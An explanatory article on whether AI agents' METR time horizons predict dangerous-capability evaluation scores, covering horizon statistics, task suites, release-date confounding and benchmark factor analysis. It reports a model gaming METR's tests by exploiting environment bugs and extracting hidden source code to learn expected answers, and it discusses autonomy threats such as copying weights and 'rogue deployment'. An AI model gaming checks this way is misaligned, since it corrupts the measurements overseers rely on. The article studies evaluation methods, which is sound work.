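# Do AI agents' time horizons predict their scores on dangerous capability evaluations?

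## What time horizons and dangerous capability evaluations measure

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run code, open files and search the web, often over many steps without human input. A *time horizon* measures an agent's ability by how long skilled humans need for the tasks that the agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. A *dangerous capability evaluation* tests whether a model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as hacking, automating AI research or running itself without human help.

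The time horizon comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests the most capable AI models. It gives each model one number, in ordinary units of time. There are many dangerous capability evaluations, and few people outside the field can interpret their scores, so it would be convenient if the time horizon could stand in for them. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, partly with this sort of use in mind. They discussed what longer horizons imply for dangerous capabilities and noted that many developers have committed to choosing their safeguards according to measured capabilities. Whether the time horizon can serve this purpose depends on how METR calculates it and on what the evaluations measure.

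### How METR computes a horizon

METR starts with people. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can. The geometric mean of the successful attempts becomes the length of the task. (If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the length is two hours.)

The agent then attempts each task several times. Kwa and colleagues ran each agent eight times on each task, while METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where the organisation posts new results, reports six runs. Each run counts as a success or a failure. For tasks with a graded score, METR sets the cut-off for success at human level. On eight-hour research tasks, for example, the agent must match the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

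That leaves a list of task lengths with a success rate beside each. METR fits a logistic curve to it, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here *p* is the chance that the agent succeeds, *t* is the time the task takes a human, and *h* and *β* are parameters fitted to each agent's results. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The slope *β* determines how fast *p* falls as tasks get longer.

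For an agent with a horizon of two hours and a slope of 1, using natural logarithms, the formula simplifies to *p* = *h*/(*h* + *t*). The agent should succeed on 80% of attempts at 30-minute tasks, 50% at two-hour tasks and 20% at eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore 30 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in measured models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

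The slope can differ considerably between models, however. For Claude Opus 4.5, *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* in The Decoder gave a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, which imply a slope of about 0.58. An agent with the same 50% horizon but a slope of 1 would have an 80% horizon of 72 minutes, almost three times as long. The 80% horizon may well be more informative than the 50% horizon for a danger test in which a single mistake ends the attempt.

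A 50% horizon of two hours describes the difficulty of tasks by how long they take humans, not how long the agent works. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success on a particular two-hour task can also be far from 50%. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Since these tasks are about equally long, something other than length affects which of them the agent can do. If that factor is related to the subject of the task, an agent with a single overall horizon could have quite different abilities in hacking and in machine learning.

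A time horizon also depends on which humans are timed, so it is not an absolute measure of what an agent can do. In a small experiment on METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix an issue as the people who maintained the code. The agents' success rates matched what the contractors' times would predict but were lower than the maintainers' times would suggest. METR therefore advises people to think of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours.

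### The tasks behind the number

The original suite had 170 tasks from three sources. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97 software tasks that take humans between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine learning research engineering problems, each counted as eight hours of human work. The remaining 66 tasks, called Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), are single steps of a programmer's work that take between one and 30 seconds. METR wrote them to place very weak, early models on the same scale.

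In the shortest task, which takes a person three seconds, the agent must pick out which of four file names belongs to a shell script. In a nine-minute task, it must fix a bug in the input files of a molecular dynamics simulation. In a task of just under an hour, it must write a program that converts data from one format to another, inferring the conversion rules from examples. In an eight-hour task, it must speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of about 30 by writing custom code for a graphics processor.

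All of these tasks have complete instructions, require no background knowledge of a project, and have answers that a program can check. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the environment changes while the agent works, and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. Performance improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy tasks, though, so messiness seems to lower performance without changing the trend. Some of the tasks come from cybersecurity and AI research, so the suite partly overlaps with the dangerous capability evaluations it might predict.

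The paper found that the best models' 50% horizon on this suite doubled about every 207 days between 2019 and 2025, rising from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. It treats the trend as more reliable than any single point on it. Tasks that take humans the same time vary widely in difficulty for models, so a suite that happens to contain easy ones will raise all models' horizons at once.

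In January 2026 METR released a revised version, Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1). It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, for a total of 228. The number of tasks that take humans eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had timed humans on only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. METR also moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute.

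The models themselves had not changed, and their horizons did:

| Model | Original suite (minutes) | TH1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (version 0314) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (version 1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

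Nearly all the new values lie inside the old confidence intervals, which were wide, but some comparisons between models changed. Opus 4.5 had slightly more than twice the horizon of GPT-5 on the old suite and about one and a half times on the new one. The two versions of GPT-4, which had been well separated, now have about the same horizon. Estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, so measured growth is faster. The doubling time since 2023 is 131 days on TH1.1, against 165 on the original suite, and since 2024 it is 89 days against 109. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. In March 2026 it also corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements, so the January values are not final.

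The software used to run a model on test tasks also affects its measured performance. When METR ran the same tasks under both systems, o3 had a time horizon of 94 minutes under Vivaria and 78 under Inspect. METR took this as reasonable evidence that Vivaria's set-up had elicited somewhat stronger performance. *Elicitation* is the use of prompting, tools and extra training to bring out a model's best performance. Time horizon tests and dangerous capability evaluations often come from different organisations that elicit performance differently, so a model can look stronger on one than on the other for reasons that have little to do with its capabilities.

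By early 2026 METR was running out of hard tasks. It estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), a METR staff member, wrote that she did not take the specific number literally, since the suite has few very long tasks and the human times for many of those are guesses. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explained why the interval is lopsided. To put an upper bound on a model's ability, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the suite. This is *saturation*, which occurs when the best models score so near a test's maximum that the test no longer separates them. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, in May 2026, it posted a notice that measurements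 above 16 hours are unreliable on this suite.

METR published its next update, with a task set called TH2, on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented it as evidence on how far public models could accelerate AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which retells a report by MIT Technology Review, the update adds tasks that would take humans far longer than any in the original suite, and more open-ended tasks that require judgment. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, and models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding. Newsroom America puts the doubling time on the earlier plot at four months, which is close to the TH1.1 figure for models since 2023 and much shorter than the seven months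 METR gave for the whole period from 2019.

### What the danger tests score

Cyber evaluations test hacking. Their simplest form is the capture-the-flag challenge, a self-contained exercise in which the solver must find a hidden string in a target system. In a typical challenge, the agent gets the address of a small web application with a security flaw and must return the contents of a file that can be read only by exploiting the flaw. Each challenge is scored pass or fail, so the score over a set of challenges is a pass rate. A cyber range is a simulated network on which the agent must carry out a multi-step attack, in which it gets in, steals passwords, moves from machine to machine and reaches the target. Testers can count how many steps the agent completed as well as record whether it finished the attack.

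AI research evaluations measure how much a model could contribute to building better models. METR has used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers try to train a language model as fast as possible on standard hardware. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR gave six models a highly optimised record from March 2026 and up to $10,000 per run to improve on it. The score is the speed-up, which was about 1.5% for Opus 4.8 and about 1% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5 made no real progress once METR had checked its apparent gains. METR converted these results into an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which spending on a human or an AI produces the same improvement. It is an amount of money and is unrelated to the time horizon despite the similar name. In a separate expert rating, the contest's maintainer estimated that about 70% of the models' ideas could in principle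 go into the project, though many were not very original.

Autonomy evaluations concern agents that act outside human control. An example task would be to rent a server, copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) to it and start the copy running. The tester can again record full success or count steps. Some work on autonomy produces a judgement instead of a score. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises a study of internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, in which METR judged it plausible that agents inside these companies were able and motivated to set up a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents operating on its own without any human knowing. METR based this judgement on capability, alignment (whether a model's aims fit what its makers intend) and monitoring, and only capability resembles what a time horizon measures.

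These differences in kind affect any comparison with horizons. Suppose a cyber test consisted entirely of four-hour tasks, and an agent's success on them followed METR's curve exactly, with a slope of 1. The horizon would then predict the pass rate perfectly. An agent with a one-hour horizon would score 20%, one with four hours 50%, one with 16 hours 80% and one with 64 hours 94%. Each step is a fourfold increase in the horizon, and the gains are 30, 30 and 14 points. A straight line through those scores would make the link appear weaker at the top, but the last gain is smaller only because the pass rate cannot exceed 100%.

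Attacks with many steps curve the relationship between time horizon and score the other way. If a range has 30 steps in a row and an agent cannot recover from a failed step, an agent with a 90% chance of success at each step completes the whole attack about 4% of the time. That rises to 21% with a 95% chance per step, and to 55% with a 98% chance. Real agents can retry, so these numbers are only illustrative. But as agents improve, the number of steps they complete will rise steadily, while the number of attacks they complete stays near zero and then jumps. The same horizon could therefore predict one of these scores well and the other badly.

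### Rising together, ranking alike and crossing a line

The claim that time horizons "predict" scores on dangerous capability evaluations can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may provide little support for the others.

The weakest sense in which time horizons could predict scores on dangerous capability evaluations is that the two rise together over time. The horizons of leading models went from under four minutes for GPT-4 to more than five hours for Opus 4.5 in less than three years. Scores on nearly any test on which models improved over those years will correlate highly with time horizons. This correlation is still of some use to a forecaster who wants to know roughly how good models will be at hacking in a year and is willing to assume that whatever drove both trends will continue to do so.

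A stronger claim is that among models released around the same time, those with longer horizons also score higher on dangerous capability evaluations. This would have to be true for a regulator or developer to use horizons to decide which new models deserve an expensive cyber test. It is much harder to check, because the horizons of such models are close together compared with their error bars. In January 2026, these ran from 117 to 480 minutes for GPT-5 and from 170 to 729 minutes for Opus 4.5. Part of that error is common to all models, so the ranking may be more reliable than the overlap suggests, but the two versions of GPT-4 show that a gap between models with similar horizons can disappear when the tasks change. There are also few models to compare. TH1.1 began with 14, and in the summer of 2026 METR still listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a horizon.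 METR says it tends to prioritize evaluations that people use to assess autonomy-related risks, so the models with horizons are not a random sample.

The strongest of the three claims is that a particular horizon value indicates when a model has crossed a danger threshold. Only this claim depends on the absolute level of the horizons. If METR's human times were all twice as long as they should be, correcting them would halve every horizon without changing the order of the models or any correlation on a logarithmic scale. But the date on which models reached a ten-hour horizon, for example, would move later by one doubling time, which is three to four months at the recent pace. The gap between contractors and maintainers is much larger, at two to four doublings.

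Developers do not usually write their thresholds in hours. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that Anthropic's threshold for AI research is the point where its AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI). Comparing a time horizon with that threshold requires knowing what horizon corresponds to a doubling of research speed. METR spent 11 weeks inside the company with its internal data. Its best guess was that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 for the speed-up, and that about 80% of the speed-up came from the company's use of its own AI.

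## Why a correlation across models can mislead

Much of the evidence on whether time horizons predict danger scores is a correlation across models. A researcher takes the models that have both numbers and calculates how closely the two follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 (one falls as the other rises, exactly along a line) through 0 (no straight-line relationship) to 1 (both rise exactly along a line). The correlation can be close to 1 just because both numbers went up over the same years, and poor data can bring it close to 0 even when the two abilities do go together.

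### Six invented models

Suppose a developer releases six models at regular intervals, and each has a time horizon and a score on a cyber test. The time horizons are written as logarithms, so adding the same amount always multiplies the horizon by the same factor. All the numbers are made up.

| Model | Log-horizon | Cyber score | Horizon minus trend | Cyber minus trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | +0.29 | +0.21 |
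| 2 | 2.5 | 3.5 | −0.63 | +0.33 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 4.5 | +0.46 | −0.56 |
| 4 | 6.5 | 6.5 | −0.46 | −0.44 |
| 5 | 9.5 | 9 | +0.63 | +0.17 |
| 6 | 10.5 | 11 | −0.29 | +0.29 |

The correlation between horizons and cyber scores is about 0.98. The last two columns show each model's *residuals*, the gaps between its actual values and those predicted by a straight-line trend across releases (the horizon trend rises by 1.91 per release and the cyber trend by 1.89). The correlation between the two columns of residuals is about −0.17. Model 3, for example, has a longer horizon than the trend predicts, but its cyber score falls further below the trend than any other model's.

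The second figure also follows directly from three ordinary correlations:

$$r_{HC\cdot T}=\frac{r_{HC}-r_{HT}\,r_{CT}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{HT}^2)(1-r_{CT}^2)}}$$

Newer models are better at nearly everything, so almost any two abilities will correlate across models of different ages. This is *release-date confounding*. Time horizon has a correlation of 0.989 with order of release, and cyber score has a correlation of 0.994 with order of release. If horizon and cyber score were related only through these trends, the correlation between them would be the product of those two numbers, 0.983. The actual correlation is 0.981, so the trends account for all of it.

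The 0.98 correlation describes how well the horizon predicts the cyber score for someone who knows nothing else about a model, not even when it came out. In this example, a straight-line prediction from the horizon typically misses the cyber score by about 0.8 points, on a test where scores run from 1.5 to 11. That is a good prediction, but release dates are public, and a prediction from the order of release is better, typically missing by only about 0.4 points.

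The correlation of −0.17 is the relevant figure for comparing two models released in the same month. For such a pair, knowing which model has the longer time horizon doesn't help predict which is better at hacking.

Neither figure shows whether training a model to do longer tasks would make it better at hacking. Both abilities might rise because developers spend more on computing every year. Or the ability to do longer tasks might improve hacking, but rise so steadily that nobody could tell its effect from the passing of time. In that case, removing the trend would remove most of the evidence for a real link. So a detrended correlation near zero means the data offer no evidence of a link beyond the shared trend. It doesn't show that the abilities are unrelated.

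### Release dates in real data

Release date is a large confounder in practice. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) puts the rank correlation between a model's capability and its release date at 0.88 across 757 models. (A rank correlation uses only the order of the values, not their size.)

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, examined 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding and science. He removed the trend over time by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores against release date. Release date accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variance in scores, depending on the benchmark. If release date were the only link between two benchmarks at those extremes, their scores would still correlate at about 0.58.

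Most of the link remained, unlike in the invented example. The residuals were still positively correlated for all ten pairs of benchmarks, with an average correlation of 0.71. The share of variance along the *general factor* fell from 90% to 77%. This factor is a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports that a similar adjustment on another set of benchmarks lowered the first factor's share of their common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. That drop grew from about 15 percentage points to 24 when the analysis treated each base model, rather than each configuration, as one unit, so the size of the correction depends partly on what counts as a model.

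A cruder check is to split the models by era. If a correlation exists only because newer models are better, it should shrink among models from the same short period. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) divided 53 models into two groups at October 2024 and repeated, within each group, its analyses of how benchmarks relate to each other. Eight of the nine results held in both groups.

These studies make it likely that some general ability remains after adjusting for release dates. They provide much less evidence about hacking or self-replication, since Krakauer's five benchmarks include neither. The adjustment also assumes a straight-line trend. If horizons and cyber scores both sped up in 2024, a single line through either will be too low at the ends and too high in the middle, and that alone will make the residuals correlate.

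### How a real link can disappear

Comparing only models of about the same age would limit the effect of release dates. But such models differ little, and a narrow range of values lowers a correlation even when the underlying relationship stays the same.

METR's own tasks are an example of how a narrow range can weaken a correlation. Across the original suite, human time explained 83% of the variance in models' average success on a task. A reader commenting on *How to game the METR plot*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, refitted the line without the 66 tasks that take people a few seconds. The share of variance explained fell to 51%, but the slope hardly changed, going from 7.2 to 7.6 percentage points of success lost per doubling of human time. A commenter from METR noted that if every task took 47 minutes, human time would explain none of the variance, however strongly it affected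 success over a wider range. A study limited to recent models should therefore report the slope, because a narrow range distorts the slope much less than the correlation.

Noise makes this worse. One of the main authors of the original horizon paper, writing for METR (2026), put the usual error bars at about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for recent models. Random error in either measure shrinks a correlation by a known amount:

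$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_H R_C}, \qquad R = \frac{\text{variance of true values}}{\text{variance of true values} + \text{variance of errors}}$$

Uncertainty of a factor of two each way in a time horizon corresponds to a standard deviation of about half a doubling. Suppose the true correlation is 0.9 and the cyber test is free of error. Across several years of models, whose horizons might have a standard deviation of two doublings, the observed correlation would be 0.87. Among models released in the same season, with a standard deviation of half a doubling, it would be 0.64, and if the cyber test were equally noisy it would be 0.45. These figures are somewhat too low, because all models share part of the error. Testers may add further scatter if they set different token budgets, which limit how much text a model can read and write in one attempt.

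Running each model more often on the same tasks would not reduce the error much. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. If attempts were independent and the chance of success depended only on the task's length, a model's attempts at a task would all have the same outcome about 60% of the time. The observed figure was 83%. Since repeating a task mostly gives the same result, the way to reduce the error is to add tasks.

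A correlation is also imprecise when it is based on few models. With the six models in the invented example, the detrended correlation of −0.17 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.91 to 0.84, so the true correlation could be strongly negative or strongly positive. With 14 models, the number METR re-estimated for TH1.1, a detrended correlation of 0.5 would have an interval from about −0.07 to 0.82, so even a fairly strong link could easily fail to reach statistical significance.

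The choice of models also affects the correlation. METR left 19 older models out of TH1.1, partly because some had been far from the frontier when they were released. Leaving them out is sensible for plotting the frontier, but a detrended correlation depends entirely on models that lie above or below the trend, and a sample of frontier models has few of them.

Saturation can also hide differences between models. If three models solve 38, 39 and 39 of 40 hacking challenges, the one-challenge gap may be luck, even if one model is far better than the others at attacks harder than any in the set. The same thing happens when a test is so hard that every model scores zero.

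### Hacking tasks inside the horizon suite

METR measures time horizons on a suite that includes cyber tasks, so part of any correlation between horizons and cyber scores comes from overlap in what the two measure. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that METR chose the tasks to indicate how well agents could assist AI research, so the same is true of correlations with scores on AI research tests.

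The overlap was heaviest among tasks that take people between one and four hours, the range through which the best horizons climbed in 2025. The appendix to the HCAST paper lists and describes the tasks by length, and *How to game the METR plot* uses this list to work out which tasks the models faced. The original suite had only 14 tasks in that range, and most HCAST tasks of about that length are capture-the-flag challenges or machine learning engineering.

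METR put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon at 59 minutes, even though the model succeeded on almost 60% of the tasks between one and two hours long. The estimate was that low because the model failed all six tasks between two and four hours, most of which were capture-the-flag challenges. The post's author suspects that Anthropic was being careful about training its models to hack at the time. If that guess is right, a safety decision about one dangerous skill lowered a figure that people read as general ability.

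A developer that trains its models on hacking contests and machine learning problems will raise their time horizons, whether or not it has METR in mind. There are so few tasks in the range that one or two extra successes make a visible difference. The same training would also raise cyber scores, so the horizon would appear to predict them even though the training caused both increases. TH1.1 has more long tasks, but all 73 additions came from HCAST, so the overlap probably remains.

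Suppose hacking ability and all other ability were independent, with the same spread across models, and a quarter of the overall measure came from hacking. The overall measure would still correlate with hacking ability at 0.32. If half of it came from hacking, the correlation would be 0.71. This overlap matters little to someone who only wants a convenient proxy for hacking ability, but it is a problem for anyone who takes the correlation as evidence that hacking depends on general ability. METR publishes its results task by task, so researchers can address the problem by refitting each horizon without the cyber tasks and then correlating it with an outside cyber test.

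Published answers could also make the two measures correlate. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that about 34% of HCAST's tasks have public solutions, though he could not establish exactly how many of those METR used for its horizons. If some of these tasks are old hacking contests, a model trained on the write-ups will do better on them and on any cyber benchmark made from similar contests.

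### One model, three horizons

A horizon can also depend on the scoring rule, regardless of the number of tasks. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on TH1.1 and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had run with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task the model included exploits in its intermediate submissions to get information about hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

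| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left it with no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

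Sol's highest time horizon estimate is at least 24 times its lowest, or about 4.6 doublings, depending on how METR scored the cheating. By comparison, the rise on TH1.1 from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 was about 6.5 doublings. If each doubling went with ten more points on some cyber test, the choice of scoring rule would shift the prediction for Sol by about 46 points. The confidence intervals do not account for this choice. METR (2026) calculates them by resampling task families, tasks and attempts and refitting the curve, so they cover only sampling variation under one scoring rule.

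The standard rule may also distort the comparison with cyber tests. Under METR's rule, a model fails a software task if it exploits a flaw in the test environment to read a hidden file, but similar behaviour may be the solution to a capture-the-flag challenge. A model that is unusually good at hacking could therefore get a short horizon. The rule is still reasonable, since the aim is to find out whether the model can do the task it was set. METR adds that prompts and the wording of instructions affect how often models cheat, so the cheating rate isn't purely a property of the model.

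To judge how capable Sol was, METR relied instead on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research. Sol's time horizon could not replace the other tests, because METR needed them to interpret it.

### Whether hours can measure difficulty

Some critics doubt that human time is a sensible scale for difficulty. *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, an essay on LessWrong, notes that Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, and asks whether Amundsen's achievement was therefore three-fifths as hard. Tasks can be difficult because they need physical work, calculation, persuasion or a new idea, and the essay questions whether hours can measure all of these on one scale. Machines also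 may not find the same tasks hard as people do. A reader of *How to game the METR plot* gives the example of long multiplication, which takes a person longer with every extra digit, while a calculator gets every answer right until the result no longer fits. Epoch AI gives real examples of AI systems that could quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read, at a time when AI systems scored little over 40% on simple computer tasks that took people under two minutes.

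If a two-hour hacking task and a two-hour machine learning task are not even roughly equally hard for a model, there is little reason to expect one time horizon to predict performance on both.

Witkin objects to how METR timed the tasks. The original paper used 286 successful human attempts on 97 HCAST tasks, or about three per task. METR recruited the people mainly through its staff's professional contacts and paid them by the hour, which rewards slowness, although it also paid bonuses for finishing quickly. A uniform error in these times would not affect the correlations, but one that differs between subject areas would. Three people per task is too few to rule out, for example, that METR recruited fast machine learning engineers and slow hackers. Its hacking tasks would then look longer than they should, and models that are good at them would get horizons that are too long.

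Comparing horizons with general capability indices can also mislead. One such index is the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), a single score per model that Epoch AI fits from results on many benchmarks. Horizons and the ECI are less independent than they look, because both come from related statistical models that turn success rates into a position on a scale. *How to game the METR plot* recovers the steady growth in log-horizons from each model's overall accuracy on HCAST, without looking at which tasks it solved. Both measures also moved from easier material to long, multi-step problems at about the time developers began training models to reason step by step. If the newer problems separate models more sharply, the tests will make both measures appear to accelerate, even if the models improved at a constant rate. This has not been established, and it would affect the spacing between models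 more than their order.

The best reply to these doubts is that human time does predict success within METR's field. It explains a substantial 51% of the variance even without the very short tasks, and Nguyen and Fithian, who used a more flexible statistical model, also found that it strongly predicts success across the whole suite. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* concedes that a measure can be useful without a good theory behind it if it varies with the thing of interest. This has to be checked for each kind of task. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the length of a video was too weakly related to the difficulty of questions about it to give a horizon at all. Nguyen and Fithian cite later work that found a weak relationship between human time and success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Even in software, OpenAI found that the price of jobs in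 SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming work, was unrelated to a model's success on them, though price ought to reflect engineers' hours. The METR author who reported this did not know why.

The relationship between human time and difficulty for AI models is uneven within METR's own suite too. The curve Nguyen and Fithian fitted to it is nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, so a model whose horizon grows from three minutes to 30 has improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, though both have gained a factor of ten. In practice, this has little effect on correlations that use log-horizons, which treat equal multiplications as equal gains. When Nguyen and Fithian estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it to minutes, the rescaled estimates were almost identical to METR's log-horizons. For software tasks, the logarithm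 of the published horizon is therefore a reasonable ability score to compare with scores on dangerous capability evaluations, even where its translation into minutes is wrong.

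## Factor analyses of benchmark scores

Whether a time horizon based mostly on software tasks also predicts hacking or self-replication scores depends on how strongly models' abilities correlate. If a model that is good at one thing is nearly always good at everything else, any decent measure of one ability will also predict the others. Researchers study this with *factor analysis*, a group of methods that psychologists developed to find out whether people's scores on many tests reflect a few underlying abilities. Most published analyses include no hacking or self-replication tests, so they provide only indirect evidence about dangerous capabilities.

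### How closely benchmarks agree

Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between pairs of benchmarks in its database and found a median of 0.73. The median was only slightly higher for two benchmarks in the same category (maths, coding, reasoning or other), at 0.79, than for two from different categories, at 0.68. The summary gives the number of benchmarks as 17, but the notes on method give it as 15 and swap the 0.79 and 0.68, apparently by mistake.

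Each pair of benchmarks only needed at least five models in common for Epoch to include it. A correlation of 0.73 from five models has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.43 to 0.98, so the median correlation over many pairs is much more informative than that of any single pair.

Epoch also warns that confounding by release date can inflate these figures. For example, METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, while Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its scores can more easily diverge from those on other tests.

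### From correlations to a general factor

Principal component analysis starts from a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. The analyst rescales each column to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores doesn't dominate. The next step is to calculate the correlation between every pair of columns, which gives a square matrix *R*. The analyst then looks for a set of weights, one per benchmark, whose squares add up to 1 and which give the weighted sum of a model's scores the largest possible variance across models. These weights *w* solve

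$$R\,w=\lambda\,w$$

where *λ*, the eigenvalue, is the variance of the weighted sum. The solution with the largest *λ* is the first principal component. With *K* rescaled benchmarks the total variance is *K*, so this component accounts for a share *λ*/*K*. The second component is the weighted sum with the most variance among those that are uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

Epoch's medians make a small example. Suppose there are two coding benchmarks and two maths benchmarks, with correlations of 0.79 within each subject and 0.68 across subjects. The components are:

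| Component | Coding A | Coding B | Maths A | Maths B | Eigenvalue | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.15 | 79% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0.43 | 11% |
| 3 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 5% |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0.21 | 5% |

The first component weights all four benchmarks equally, so it measures general ability. The second is the difference between coding and maths. A model that scores one standard deviation above average on both coding benchmarks and average on both maths benchmarks is about 0.6 standard deviations above average on the first component and 1.5 standard deviations towards coding on the second.

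A large general component is no extra evidence beyond the correlations themselves. If the average correlation between benchmarks is *r̄*, then

$$\frac{\lambda_1}{K}\;\ge\;\frac{1+(K-1)\,\bar r}{K}$$

and any set of tests with high positive correlations must produce one. Whatever inflates the correlations, such as release dates, inflates the component too.

Even a dominant component can predict a single benchmark only roughly. In the example, the general component leaves 21% of the variance in each benchmark unexplained, so predictions from it are typically off by 0.46 standard deviations.

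Principal components mix what benchmarks share with what is peculiar to each one, including noise. Factor analysis in the strict sense separates them with an explicit model:

$$z_{ij}=a_j\,g_i+e_{ij},\qquad r_{jk}=a_j\,a_k$$

Here *z* is model *i*'s rescaled score on benchmark *j*, *g* is the model's position on the general factor, *a* is the benchmark's loading (how strongly it reflects the factor), and *e* is the part of the score specific to that benchmark. If one factor is enough, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.9 and 0.8, for example, imply a correlation of 0.72. If some benchmarks correlate more than this, the analyst can add another factor for them.

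When there are several factors, many sets of loadings fit the data equally well. Analysts usually *rotate* the solution, which means choosing the set in which each test loads heavily on few factors. Rotation moves variance from the largest factor to the others.

The analyst also has to decide how many factors to keep. In a common method called parallel analysis, the analyst shuffles each column of the table separately, which destroys the correlations between columns, then recalculates the eigenvalues, and repeats this many times. The analyst keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than 95% of the corresponding eigenvalues from the shuffled tables. In Krakauer's analysis of five benchmarks, the first eigenvalue was 4.50 against a threshold of 2.06, and the second was 0.35 against 1.48, so he kept one factor.

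### The second component in Epoch's data

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to the scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks. The analysis included only benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores, and estimated missing scores from those of the five most similar models. The first component explained about half the variance and had positive weights on all the benchmarks.

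The second component was borderline in a parallel analysis. It had positive weights on tests of agentic work, such as The Agent Company (0.42) and OSWorld (0.35), and negative weights on vision tests and on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems (−0.26). The five highest-scoring models on this component were all Claude models, from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to Claude Opus 4, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. The post calls the component "Claudiness" and attributes it to Anthropic's priorities. Filling in missing scores from similar models could exaggerate this pattern, since the models most similar to a Claude model are often other Claude models.

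*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which presents the statistical framework behind the index, acknowledges that a single number cannot fully describe a model's capabilities and cites this component as an example.

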